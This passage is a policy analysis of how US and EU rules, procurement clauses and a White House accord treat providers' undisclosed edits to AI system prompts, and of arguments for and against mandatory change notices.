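California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Adding a line to the system prompt doesn't change the weights, so it probably doesn't count as modifying the model. Each large developer must also explain how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to report, so companies largely set the threshold themselves.

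The law mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 would not have met the definition. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline. Neither law requires a company to log the context of ordinary requests.

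### What the federal government can demand as a customer

Federal agencies have more power over prompts because they can write conditions into contracts. A July 2025 executive order required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and listed disclosing the system prompt as one way for vendors to be open about any ideological judgments. The White House budget office then issued guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

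The guidance requires agencies to request an acceptable use policy, user resources, a way to report bad outputs, and a summary card for the model, system or data. It lists system prompts only under "enhanced" information, which an agency may request if its planned use calls for it. This information can also include whether a reseller has added its own system prompt. A footnote advises agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds features or components, but rewording an existing prompt doesn't add a feature or component. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

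Lawfare rightly criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves, since a vendor can leave an edit out of its own card. Its other criticism, that existing contracts get "a free pass", goes too far, because Vought tells agencies to amend those contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, went further with a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Its June draft would have required 30 days' notice before any planned material change, according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The draft also named system prompts among the places where contractors must not embed partisan judgments. The final clause mostly dropped that language, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for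 new contracts* (2026). The final clause requires notice within seven days of a material change that makes outputs more biased, less truthful or otherwise worse, or that weakens the model's guardrails.

Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency gets no advance warning. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm found. This trigger is flawed because a contractor that never tests its edits may never identify one that did harm.

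Claude Code's decline shows how the rule might work, although the clause did not yet exist. Anthropic's tests had shown a slight loss before it lowered the reasoning effort on 4 March, so notice would have been due by 11 March at the latest if the loss was material. The word limits it added on 16 April had passed its tests, and it removed them on 20 April. If Anthropic identified the harm that day, its postmortem three days later would have met the deadline, but customers would still have learned of the limits only after they were removed.

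Other parts of the clause may help more. The government can run its own automated tests on the system as configured for its users, which avoids the differences between API and app that weaken many outside audits. Contractors must also supply a summary of the model's routing decisions and retrieval sources, but only to the extent that the system records them. Before replacing a model, they must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. That is long enough to test both the old and new models with both the old and new context.

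### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that at a meeting in December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The January deadlines also include reviews by company boards, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

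The accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). How much it helps detect silent changes will depend on the January standards. If they require a company to log every production prompt and let the auditor read the log, the auditor could check a disputed edit without making the prompt public. An auditor who tests only new models before release would miss a prompt edit made the following week.

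### One edited line in a consumer chatbot

Suppose a provider adds the line "Recommend one option instead of listing several" to its chatbot's system prompt. The model's weights stay the same, but the edit could affect millions of answers about loans, medicines or political candidates.

| Rule | Must the provider log or keep the wording? | Must it test the edit? | Must it tell anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
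| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No, unless the chatbot is intended for a high-risk use | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | The prompt sent with each report | Only if the edit may undermine the safety case | The AI Office, possibly months later |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | Probably not |
| Federal guidance of December 2025 | No | No | An agency that buys the model and has asked for prompts and updates |
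| GSA clause | Only a summary of what the system already records | No, but the government may test | A federal customer, within seven days of finding material harm |
| White House Accord | Depends on the January standards | Depends on the January standards | No duty to tell the public so far |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Event logs, with contents the company chooses | By the company's own procedures | No |

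The AI Act requires chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but not what instructions the machine has. More general laws fill some of the gap. A company that expects a lawsuit in a US court has to preserve relevant evidence, which could include old prompts. A company that promises to publish its prompts and then leaves one out might face a claim of deception under consumer law. Both safeguards depend on someone first suspecting a change.

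### Whether providers should have to announce changes

The main argument for requiring providers to give notice of changes is that detecting a change from outside is laborious and uncertain, while the provider already knows the date and wording of its own edit. A customer who knows both can test the affected behaviour directly. In June the GSA asked for comments on changes that could "covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions" while the contractor stayed the same. Members of the public who ask a chatbot about medicines have the same reason for concern, but they have no contract to negotiate with the provider.

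Industry's most detailed objection is that there would be too many changes to report. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, criticized the June draft for defining a material change as any modification that "could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract, which covers almost any edit. The association called it technically infeasible to collect and report every change, because staff may update each of a system's components several times a day and automated tools may adjust them several times an hour.

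That argument is strong against reporting every server adjustment but weak against reporting edits to prompts and tool definitions. Anthropic's public list showed only 12 revisions after launch for 17 models, and volunteers tracked Claude Code's prompts through 157 versions. One of the association's own examples of a routine change that caused a failure was a reworded message to users, which suggests that small text edits deserve attention.

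A stronger objection to advance notice is that it delays urgent fixes. Under a 30-day rule, OpenAI could not have edited GPT-4o's prompt on the Sunday when it tried to reduce the model's flattery. Announcing a prompt line in advance when it blocks a new attack would also tell attackers about the weakness while it was still open. Notice after the edit avoids both problems, and a short extra delay before disclosing security fixes would give the provider time to check that they work.

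Companies also worry about trade secrets. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors could lose rights to their prompt engineering and retrieval designs. The June draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation duties, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A notice need not include the prompt's wording, though. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from their published reports if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The same rule would work for prompts if the provider also published a commitment to the full text.

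The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement also objected that most contractors don't run the models they sell and can't report what the model's provider won't tell them. The charity would be in the same position. A duty that fell only on deployers would not cover the provider's additions, the weights or the serving stack, so the duty has to start with the company that makes the change. Even a duty on providers would not have exposed Anthropic's 2025 server faults sooner, because Anthropic had not yet found them.
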